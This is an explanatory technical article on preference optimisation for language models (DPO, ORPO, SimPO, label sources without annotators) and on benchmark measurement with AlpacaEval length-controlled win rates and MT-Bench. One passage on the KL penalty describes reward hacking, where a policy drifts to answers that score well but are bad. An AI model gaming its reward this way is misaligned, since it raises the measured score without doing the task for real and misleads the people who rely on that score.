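# Preference optimisation for language models without annotated preference pairs

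## Preference pairs, DPO and ORPO, and what can replace the annotator

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model that teaches it to favour better answers over worse ones. It usually relies on a large set of comparisons, each containing a request, two answers, and a verdict from a person or a strong outside model on which answer is better. Collecting these verdicts takes time and money, so researchers have looked for ways to train without them. Their methods start with a model that already follows instructions and a set of user requests without answers or verdicts, then find another way to decide which answers are better. Assessing these methods requires knowing how close they come to training on real verdicts and how much human or strong-model judgement still reaches the model indirectly.

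### From text predictor to assistant

Pre-training on web pages and books teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), but it does not reward useful replies to questions. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for turning such a model into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the method. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce those answers token by token. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), used about 13,000 prompts. For each of 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's outputs, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the assistant so that its answers to another 31,000 prompts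 earned high scores from the reward model.

An instruction-tuned model has gone through at least the first of these steps, and often all of them. Methods that try to do without annotators usually start from such a model.

The 31,000 prompts used in the last step had no human-written reference answers, scores or rankings. But the contractors' judgements still influenced training on every prompt, because the reward model had learned from them. A method said to "need only prompts" may depend on human labels in the same way.

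Human preference labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and that reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors whose labels they had not been trained on. A substitute for the annotator should be measured against these figures rather than against a perfect ranking.

### What a pair adds to a good answer

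SFT gives a model answers to imitate but no information about what to avoid. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the preferred answers from a public set of ranked dialogues. During training, the likelihood of the dispreferred answers rose along with that of the preferred ones, because the model was learning the general features of dialogue, which both kinds of answer share.

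A preference pair supplies the missing contrast. It consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. The pair is annotated if a person or a strong outside model decided which answer was better. Comparisons are also easier to collect than good answers, since an annotator who could not write a good summary can often tell which of two is better.

The most common public source of annotated pairs is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which takes 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt. GPT-4 was the annotator and scored all 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written rationale for each score. It read the four answers to a prompt together to keep its scoring consistent. The resulting dataset contains 340,025 comparisons.

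Most training runs use a reduced version of the dataset. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) kept one pair per prompt. The chosen answer was the one with the highest average score, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the other three. Always rejecting the worst answer would have made the pairs too easy and too uniform. Common releases in this form hold about 61,000 prompts. To test what the rejected answers contribute, the team also tried a further round of SFT on only the top-ranked answers. This slightly lowered their model's benchmark scores, while training on the pairs raised them.

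### From the Bradley-Terry model to DPO

A ranking is a yes-or-no fact, and gradient training needs something smoother. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$:

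$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. The formula puts all answers on a single scale of quality, so it cannot represent people who on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

To fit a reward model to annotated pairs, one minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The older recipe then trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ (the model under training) to maximise

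$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty matters because a reward model is only reliable on answers like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, training will lead the policy to odd answers that score well but are bad. This is one form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure.

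Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal with neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high-reward answers. The trouble is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. But the equation also works backwards, with the reward on the left:

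$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels. What is left contains only probabilities that anyone with the two models can calculate. Write $h_\theta(y)$ for an answer's log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Putting the trainable policy in the place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability then gives the DPO loss for one pair:

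$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,h_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,h_\theta(y)$ is the implicit reward. It scores an answer by how much more or less likely DPO training has made the model to produce it, and some methods use this score to rank new answers.

Each training step raises the log-likelihood of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step depends on the factor $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$, which is large when the implicit reward is higher for the rejected answer than for the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model can degenerate. Lowering the likelihood of the rejected answer also seems to help. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) call this a "negative gradient" in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal,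 On-Policy Data*. In their comparisons, methods that used a negative gradient or fresh samples from the policy generally beat methods that only raised the likelihood of good answers.

### What ORPO and SimPO leave out

DPO needs a reference model alongside the policy, and the policy must already have had SFT. When Tunstall and colleagues applied DPO to a model without SFT, it performed very poorly and struggled even with the chat format.

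Odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) removes both requirements. It works with the length-averaged likelihood $P_\theta(y \mid x)$, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and with the odds $P_\theta/(1-P_\theta)$. The loss that Hong and colleagues propose is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;-\; \lambda\,\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

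The first term is ordinary SFT on the chosen answer. The second is a penalty that shrinks as the odds of the chosen answer rise relative to the odds of the rejected one. A small weight on this penalty is enough, and the ORPO experiments used $\lambda = 0.1$ for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and $\lambda = 0.25$ for the smaller Phi-2. ORPO thus drops the separate SFT stage and the reference model, along with the explicit penalty for drifting away from that model.

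Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) also has no reference model, but it keeps the SFT stage. Its inventors, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, object that DPO optimises a ratio between two models, whereas only one model is present when a user asks a question. A high implicit reward therefore need not mean a likely answer. In their experiments with DPO, the chosen answer had the higher average log-likelihood in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO compares these averages directly. Write $\ell_\theta(y)$ for an answer's average log-likelihood, which is its total log-likelihood under the policy divided by its length in tokens. The loss is then

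$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)] - \gamma\big)$$

Here $\beta\,\ell_\theta(y)$ is an answer's score, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's. Without the division by length, the trained models drifted towards longer and worse text. The loss has no term to keep the policy close to its starting point, so Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data for this.

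The choice of loss matters less than the papers introducing new losses suggest, according to Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They moved ORPO's SFT term into a separate stage, gave its odds ratio a $\beta$ like DPO's, and tuned every method with the same care. The other methods then did about as well as DPO or worse. Performance did depend on whether a loss compares the two answers with each other, as DPO, ORPO and SimPO all do, or pushes each answer towards its own target. Their data were ordinary fixed pairs, so the result may not carry over to pairs from cheaper sources. If it does, differences among the annotator-free methods should come more from the pairs than from the loss.

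### One pair in numbers

Suppose that, partway through DPO training with $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratio of policy to reference is $+2$ for the chosen answer to a prompt and $-1$ for the rejected one. The policy then gives the chosen answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, and the rejected answer about 0.37 times. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and $-0.1$, so the margin is 0.3. Since $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.574$, the loss is $-\log 0.574 \approx 0.554$. At the start of training, the policy and reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. A sevenfold change in probability has therefore reduced the loss only modestly. With a $\beta$ this small, minimising the loss continues to widen the margin well after the policy favours the chosen answer.

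For ORPO, let the length-averaged likelihoods be 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one. The odds are $0.5/0.5 = 1$ and $0.4/0.6 \approx 0.667$, and their ratio is 1.5. Because $\sigma(\log 1.5) = 1.5/2.5 = 0.6$, the penalty is $-\log 0.6 \approx 0.511$. The SFT term is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the total loss is about 0.744, and the comparison between the answers contributes only 0.051.

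For the same likelihoods, with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, SimPO gives a gap of $2(\log 0.5 - \log 0.4) \approx 0.446$. This is slightly below the margin $\gamma$, and the loss is about 0.720.

If the labels are swapped, so that the worse answer counts as chosen, the DPO margin becomes $-0.3$ and the loss becomes 0.854. The factor that scales the training step rises from 0.426 to 0.574, so the mislabelled pair produces a larger step than the correct one did. In ORPO, the penalty rises to 0.916, and the SFT term now trains the model directly to copy the worse answer. None of these losses can detect the mistake, so the information about which answer is better must come from outside them.

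### Whose answers are in the pair

A preference pair consists of two answers and a ranking of them. The answers are on-policy if they come from the model being trained, and off-policy otherwise. UltraFeedback's answers come from 17 models, so they are off-policy for nearly any model trained on them. Training runs often fall between the two. For their instruction-tuned models, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model, once, before training, and they describe this set-up as "closer" to on-policy. Others sample a new batch after each round of training, which *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) classes as only partially online.

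The argument for on-policy answers is that a model learns most from contrasts among answers it might actually write. Tajwar and colleagues found the benefit greatest when the reference model rarely gives the best answers, because repeated sampling lets the policy move towards them gradually. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* gives a theoretical reason. With large enough batches, each update yields a policy whose samples cover the target better, which makes the next update more accurate. The paper proves that a learner confined to samples from the original model, which lacks this improvement in coverage, can need vastly more data.

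That advantage is not universal. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization...?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same models on pairs of their own answers and on pairs from UltraFeedback. One ranking model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs, so only the origin of the answers differed. They measured results by length-controlled win rate, the share of answers that a judge model prefers to a fixed competitor's after a correction for length. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 24.6% to 34.0% on its own answers but only to 27.7% on UltraFeedback's. A weaker model, the SFT-only version of Zephyr, rose from 8.1% to 13.7% on its own answers and to 20.8% on UltraFeedback's. After that first round on other models' answers, a second round on its own answers took it to 33.3%, against 23.8% for a second round on other models' answers. Sun and colleagues infer that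 a model needs variety first and quality later. The evidence for two distinct stages comes from a handful of small models, but it gives reason to expect self-training to work better when the model is already capable.

Quality counts mostly on one side of the pair. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, held the chosen answers fixed and varied the rejected ones, and saw little change. Better chosen answers helped consistently. Their analysis drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and treats the two answers as independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

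$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model, this reduces to $\pi_w$, the distribution of the chosen answers. In that case DPO teaches the model to write only as well as its chosen answers. With the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, the exponent is 10, which gives far more weight to the contrast between the two distributions, so the special case is a poor guide to what ordinary DPO can achieve. Still, anyone who trains a model on its own output has to ask where chosen answers better than the model's average will come from.

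### What can supply the ranking

Answers sampled on-policy still have to be ranked. Tajwar and colleagues note that the standard recipes score them with a reward model trained on older preference data. When only prompts are available, the ranking might come from a few other sources.

The model itself can replace the annotator. It writes several answers to a prompt, then scores them using a second prompt with instructions for judging. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair. This assumes that the model can recognise a better answer more reliably than it can write one, but when judging, it may well overlook the same kinds of mistakes it makes when writing.

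The ranking can also come from how the answers are produced, without any grading. If a model answers once under a prompt designed to elicit a good answer and once under a prompt designed to elicit a poor one, the label is known in advance, and both answers can be paired with the original request. The label is wrong whenever the changed prompt failed to change the quality. Another method is to have the model draft an answer, revise it in an editing step, and treat the revision as chosen over the draft. If the editing improves the text, it raises the quality of the chosen answer, which is the side of the pair that Pan and colleagues found to matter most.

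A second model can replace the annotator by grading answers. Meng and colleagues scored their five samples with PairRM, then took the highest-scoring as chosen and the lowest as rejected. A second model can also write one of the two answers, assuming that a larger model's answer is better than a smaller one's.

Finally, the preference may come from a calculation on each answer. A program can check the result of a sum or run code against tests. Answers to open-ended requests are harder to check, so someone has to devise a score, and the policy will learn whatever that score rewards, intended or not.

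### Counting the labels that remain

None of these sources requires anyone to rank new answers. Annotation can still enter through the starting model's training data, any reward model or filter, seed examples that show a model how to write or grade, and the choice of prompts. The well-documented cases already introduced differ a good deal in their use of annotation at these points.

| | InstructGPT, last step (Ouyang and colleagues) | Zephyr-7B (Tunstall and colleagues) | SimPO on Llama-3-Instruct (Meng and colleagues) |
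|---|---|---|---|
| New annotated pairs | None | About 64,000 prompts with GPT-4 scores | None |
| Starting model | Contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts | About 200,000 dialogues by GPT-3.5-Turbo | Undisclosed |
| Reward model or filter | Contractors' rankings on 33,000 prompts | Hand-made rules to clean the dialogues | PairRM |
| Seed examples | None reported | One hand-written principle per quality aspect, which GPT-4 expanded | None reported |
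| Choice of prompts | Customers' requests | Six public datasets | UltraFeedback's prompts |

Tunstall and colleagues write that their model "requires no human annotation". This is true in the narrow sense, but the model is the most heavily annotated of the three in its final stage, with GPT-4 as the annotator. A count of annotations should therefore include labels from strong models as well as from humans.

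The human annotation behind the starting model is the hardest to count. Meng and colleagues say they do not know whether the released Llama and Mistral instruct models were trained with SFT alone or also on human preferences. A method that starts from such a model may be refining preferences the model already learned from thousands of annotated pairs. Starting from a base model and public SFT data makes the annotation possible to count, but the count is still not zero. The public dialogues used to train Zephyr came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, so Zephyr indirectly learns contractors' preferences by copying the style of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers.

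Prompts also carry a judgement about what is worth learning, because somebody selected them. Cui and colleagues chose theirs to exercise particular abilities, and included all the training questions from two datasets about truthfulness. Their judgement about what to include remains in the prompts after the GPT-4 scores are removed. It is a much weaker signal than a ranking. The prompts would carry a stronger signal if a project kept only those on which annotators had scored some answer highly.

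The claims "no new pairs" and "no annotated preferences anywhere" therefore need separate evidence. The first means that no human or strong model ranked answers for this round of training, which is true of both cases marked "None" in the first row of the table. The second also requires that no ranking or preference score went into the starting model, the grader, the filter, the seed examples or the selection of prompts. It allows demonstrations that people wrote for SFT, since those are labels but not preferences. Neither of the two "None" cases meets this stricter standard, because the graders in both learned from annotated comparisons. If a method starts from an instruct model with an undisclosed history, outsiders cannot check the stricter claim.

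## How the results are measured: length-controlled win rates and MT-Bench

How close a method without annotated pairs comes to DPO or ORPO depends on how researchers score the answers. Having people read them after every training run would be slow and expensive, so researchers prompt a strong language model to judge them instead. Work on preference optimisation often uses two such tests. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and MT-Bench grades each answer by itself.

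### From 805 answers to a win rate

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, which represent what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot from Stanford. Each is a single request with no follow-up. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe the procedure. The evaluated model $m$ answers every instruction once. So does the opponent $b$, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI calls gpt-4-1106-preview. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, then reads the two answers in random order and outputs the probability $f$ that the evaluated model's answer is the better one. The win rate is the average of these probabilities as a percentage:

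$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \frac{1}{805}\sum_{x} f(z_m, z_b, x)$$

Here $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two answers to instruction $x$. If the judge's probabilities on three instructions were 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the win rate would be their average, 40%. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 30% into 70%.

A model can easily raise this raw win rate by writing longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible, it scored 64.3% against its own ordinary answers. When they asked it to be concise, it scored 22.9%. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, cite an earlier comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in the answers. They also note that a model trained with DPO may write longer answers than both the preferred and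 the rejected answers in its training pairs. Some of the increase in raw win rate after preference training may therefore come from length alone.

### Setting the length difference to zero

Dubois and colleagues ask what the judge would have preferred if the two answers had been equally long. They estimate this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

$$q(m \text{ wins on } x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{s}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

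The model term is the overall difference in quality. In the length term, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and the tanh function flattens out, so making a long answer even longer changes little. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly length affected the verdicts on this model. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and the $\psi$ values let difficulty affect each model differently.

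First, a joint regression over all models on the leaderboard estimates the difficulties $\gamma_x$. Then a separate regression for each model estimates its other coefficients from the verdicts on its own answers, so adding a model to the leaderboard leaves earlier scores unchanged. A weak penalty on $\phi$ makes the fit attribute a model's results to quality first and length second.

For the length-controlled (LC) win rate, one sets the length difference to zero, which removes the middle term, and averages what remains:

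$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \frac{1}{805}\sum_{x} \sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

For example, a model might have a model term of 0.2 and a $\phi$ of 0.5, and be tested on only two instructions. On the first, the instruction term is 0.3 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. Since $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$, the length term is 0.38. The three terms sum to 0.88, which gives a 70.7% chance of winning. On the second, the instruction term is $-0.4$ and the answers are equally long, so the sum is $-0.2$ and the chance is 45.0%. The average is 57.9%, a lead of 7.9 points over 50%. Removing the length term lowers the first chance to $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62.2%, and leaves the second unchanged. The average falls to 53.6%, which cuts the model's lead by more than half. If the model's first answer had been shorter than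 the opponent's, the correction would have raised its score.

Actual scores change by similar amounts. The first three rows below come from the March 2024 leaderboard that Dubois and colleagues analysed, and the others come from experiments by Sun and colleagues.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, the opponent | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
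| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% |
| Mistral model trained with DPO on PairRM's rankings, best of 16 answers | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, SFT only | 824 | 4.3% | 8.1% |
| Zephyr-7B, one round of DPO on UltraFeedback's answers, one on its own | 2,575 | 36.9% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two rounds of DPO on its own answers | 2,473 | 50.6% | 44.5% |

The small Mistral model beats Claude 3 Opus on raw win rate but trails it by ten points on length-controlled win rate. Zephyr's answers tripled in length over its two rounds of training. Its raw win rate rose by 32.6 points and its length-controlled win rate by 25.2, so almost a quarter of the apparent improvement disappears when length is controlled for. Llama-3-8B-Instruct appears level with GPT-4 Turbo on raw win rate but is almost six points behind after the correction.

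The length correction is incomplete. GPT-4 Turbo's score still varies between 41.9% and 51.6% depending on whether it is asked for brevity or detail, and Claude 2.1's rises from 25.3% to 30.3% when it is asked for detail. Some of this difference may be deserved, because a fuller answer can be better. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits the win rate into "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness and does not depend on length, and "information mass", which does. Correcting for length may therefore also remove credit for some useful information. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes one wants to compare answers as if they were equally long. The correction changes the score but not the length of the model's answers, so some methods also control length during training.

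### The second turn of MT-Bench

MT-Bench has far fewer questions but includes follow-ups. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presents ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science and technology (STEM), and the humanities and social sciences. Each question has two turns. GPT-4 marks each answer from 1 to 10, and a model's score is the average of the 160 marks.

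The second turn tests whether a model can build on what it has already written. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Another asks for an explanation of how economic indicators are related, then for the same explanation as if to a five-year-old. A maths question gives $f(x) = 4x^3 - 9x - 14$ and asks for $f(2)$, then for an $x$ at which $f(x) = 0$. Since $f(2) = 0$, a model that answered the first part correctly can reuse 2 as the answer to the second. Human voters favoured Claude and GPT-3.5 more strongly in the second turn than in the first, so follow-ups may separate strong from weak models better.

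Judging the second turn is also harder. When Zheng and colleagues put the two turns into separate prompts, GPT-4 had trouble finding the earlier answer that the follow-up referred to. Showing it the full conversation largely solved this.

Follow-ups matter for preference optimisation because most training pairs stop after a single exchange and give a model no direct practice in continuing a conversation. An average over both turns can hide a decline on the second. If training raises a model's first-turn score from 7.6 to 7.9 but lowers its second-turn score from 6.8 to 6.5, the average stays at 7.2, although the model has become worse at conversation. A decline within one category affects the average even less. The second turns in maths account for 10 of the 160 marks, so a drop of a full point there lowers the overall score by 0.06.

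Changes in different categories can also cancel out. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 in several ways and published the scores by category, with GPT-4o as judge. The starting model averaged 7.41 and its ORPO-trained version 7.42, but coding rose from 5.60 to 6.40 and maths fell from 6.45 to 5.20. Each category has only 20 marks, so either change could be partly luck. All eight trained versions in the comparison did worse in maths than the starting model, which makes a real loss more likely. However, they are all compared with the same baseline score, which may itself have been high by chance.

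### How large a difference has to be

A benchmark uses a sample of the requests that people might make, and a different sample would give a different score. If each verdict were a plain win or loss, the standard error of a win rate $p$ over $n$ instructions would be

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{805}} \approx 0.015$$

At a win rate of 25%, the standard error is about 1.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 28%. For the raw win rate, this standard error is an upper limit, because the judge's probabilities vary somewhat less than all-or-nothing verdicts with the same average. For the LC rate, it is only a guide, because the regression smooths the verdicts but adds its own error.

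If two models' results were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be 1.5 times $\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.1 points, and only a difference above about 4 points would be convincing. But both models answer the same instructions and tend to fail on the same ones, which reduces the error. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error returns to 1.5 points and the threshold falls to about 3. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO beat the best competing method by 3.6 to 4.8 LC points, depending on the setting. A single gap of that size is only slightly above the threshold, but it is stronger evidence when it recurs across several models.

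None of this accounts for variation between training runs. Training with a different random seed produces a different model, and many papers train each method only once. Yao and colleagues ran every method with four seeds, and length-controlled win rates in their version of AlpacaEval had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.9 points across the seeds.

On MT-Bench the noise is large compared with the usual differences. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 and all 160 are independent, the standard error of the average is $2/\sqrt{160} \approx 0.16$. Scores on the two turns of a question are correlated, so the actual standard error lies between this and $2/\sqrt{80} \approx 0.22$. A gap of 0.1 is therefore smaller than one standard error. It corresponds to 16 points in total, which two answers can produce if their scores rise from 1 to 9.

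Meng and colleagues found that MT-Bench separated preference optimisation methods poorly and suspected that small differences were random. They attributed this to the small number of questions and to scoring answers one at a time. Zheng and colleagues had already warned that such scores may miss subtle differences. The judge can instead compare two answers to the same question, but the two methods can disagree. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, report both measures for a Mistral-7B model trained with DPO. After they improved the wording of the training instructions, the model's pairwise win rate on MT-Bench rose from 35.6% to 43.4%, while its average score fell from 5.03 to 4.96. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the new wording had no effect or did slight harm.

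MT-Bench also leaves little room for scores to improve. The maximum is 10, and GPT-4 scored 8.99 in 2023. Small models now start not far below that. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 7.85 before any further training, about one point below GPT-4, though different judges scored the two models. None of the seven trained versions scored higher than 7.85. An improvement of 0.1 or 0.2 points in that range is indistinguishable from noise.

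### A score belongs to its judge and opponent

Win rates on the same 805 instructions depend heavily on the opponent model. The first AlpacaEval used an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and *NILE* (2024) describes the move to GPT-4 Turbo in version 2. Yao and colleagues used the older opponent, against which Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 had an LC win rate of 93.2% before they trained it and 95.5% with their best method. Against GPT-4 Turbo, models of 7 or 8 billion parameters typically score between 20% and 40% after preference training. Yao and colleagues say that their set-up is not standard, but a reader who compared only the numbers would think that one small model was far better than the others.

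A weak opponent also reduces the differences in win rate between methods. In the regression, a given improvement in quality adds a fixed amount to the model term. Adding 0.5 raises a win rate of 25% to 35.5%, a gain of 10.5 points, but raises one of 93.2% only to 95.8%, a gain of 2.6 points. The standard error falls only from 1.5 points to 0.9, so a real improvement is harder to detect against a weak opponent.

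*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) instead trains base models with several methods and compares each result with the untrained model on the 805 instructions. The judge is gpt-4.1-mini, a newer and smaller OpenAI model, and the published figures are plain win rates, ranging from 48.6% to 94.8%. A win rate of 50% here means that training achieved nothing, whereas it would mean parity with GPT-4 Turbo if that model were the baseline. A 3-billion-parameter Llama reached 94.8% because it started from a base model that had never learned to follow instructions.

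Changing only the judge has a smaller effect. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same five models. An older GPT-4 scored 30.2%, 20.5% and 34.3% respectively, but all three judges ranked the five models in the same order. The rankings were therefore less sensitive to the choice of judge than the percentages were, at least for models this far apart.

The ranking of models can also depend on which opponent they are compared against. This happens when a judge's preferences are circular, for example when it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found such cycles in AlpacaEval and showed that rankings were highly sensitive to the opponent. It traced the cycles partly to position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because it is shown first or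 second. A tournament in which every model meets every other gave more stable results, but it needs many more verdicts. According to *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), a fixed opponent works best when it is about as capable as the models being compared. By that rule, GPT-4 Turbo is a better opponent for a model that beats it 40% of the time than for one that beats it 6% of the time.

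There is a theoretical argument for accepting this dependence. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove that any evaluation based on preference data alone must be a form of win rate if it ranks single answers as the preferences do and weights them by how often they occur. Defining such a win rate requires choosing the prompts, the opponent and the source of the preferences. Length control adds an assumption from outside the data, namely that length should not count.

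The standard combination has also been hard to reproduce since March 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-1106-preview, and a user in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, later noted that the model was gone from the API. The opponent's 805 answers are still available, but a different judge now has to compare a new model's answers with them. Later scores are comparable with older published scores only if someone re-evaluates the older models with the new judge.

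### How well the judges agree with people

The usual evidence that AlpacaEval 2 is valid is its agreement with Chatbot Arena, a site where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes yield a ranking, which Dubois and colleagues compared with AlpacaEval 2's ranking for 38 models. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.94 for the raw win rate and 0.98 for the LC rate. The improvement is not quite certain, with a p-value of 0.07. The models ranged from weak early chatbots to GPT-4 Turbo, and a test can rank such different models correctly but still fail to distinguish two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model.

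Stricter checks give lower figures. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the 2024 paper that introduced Arena-Hard, compared 20 leading models and gave a benchmark credit only when it separated two of them with 95% confidence and ranked them in the same order as human voters. With the human votes corrected for style, AlpacaEval 2's LC rate scored 83.8% and MT-Bench 30.3%. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) put the LC rate at 64.4% on a similar measure. Both papers promote their own benchmarks, which scored highest in their respective comparisons, but the low figure for MT-Bench fits what Meng and colleagues observed independently.

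On individual answers, LLM judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on MT-Bench answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the voters on 85% of comparisons in each turn, while the voters agreed with one another on 81% in the first turn and 82% in the second. GPT-4's agreement with the voters approached 100% when the models being compared were very unequal and fell to about 70% when they were close, as they are in most comparisons between training methods.

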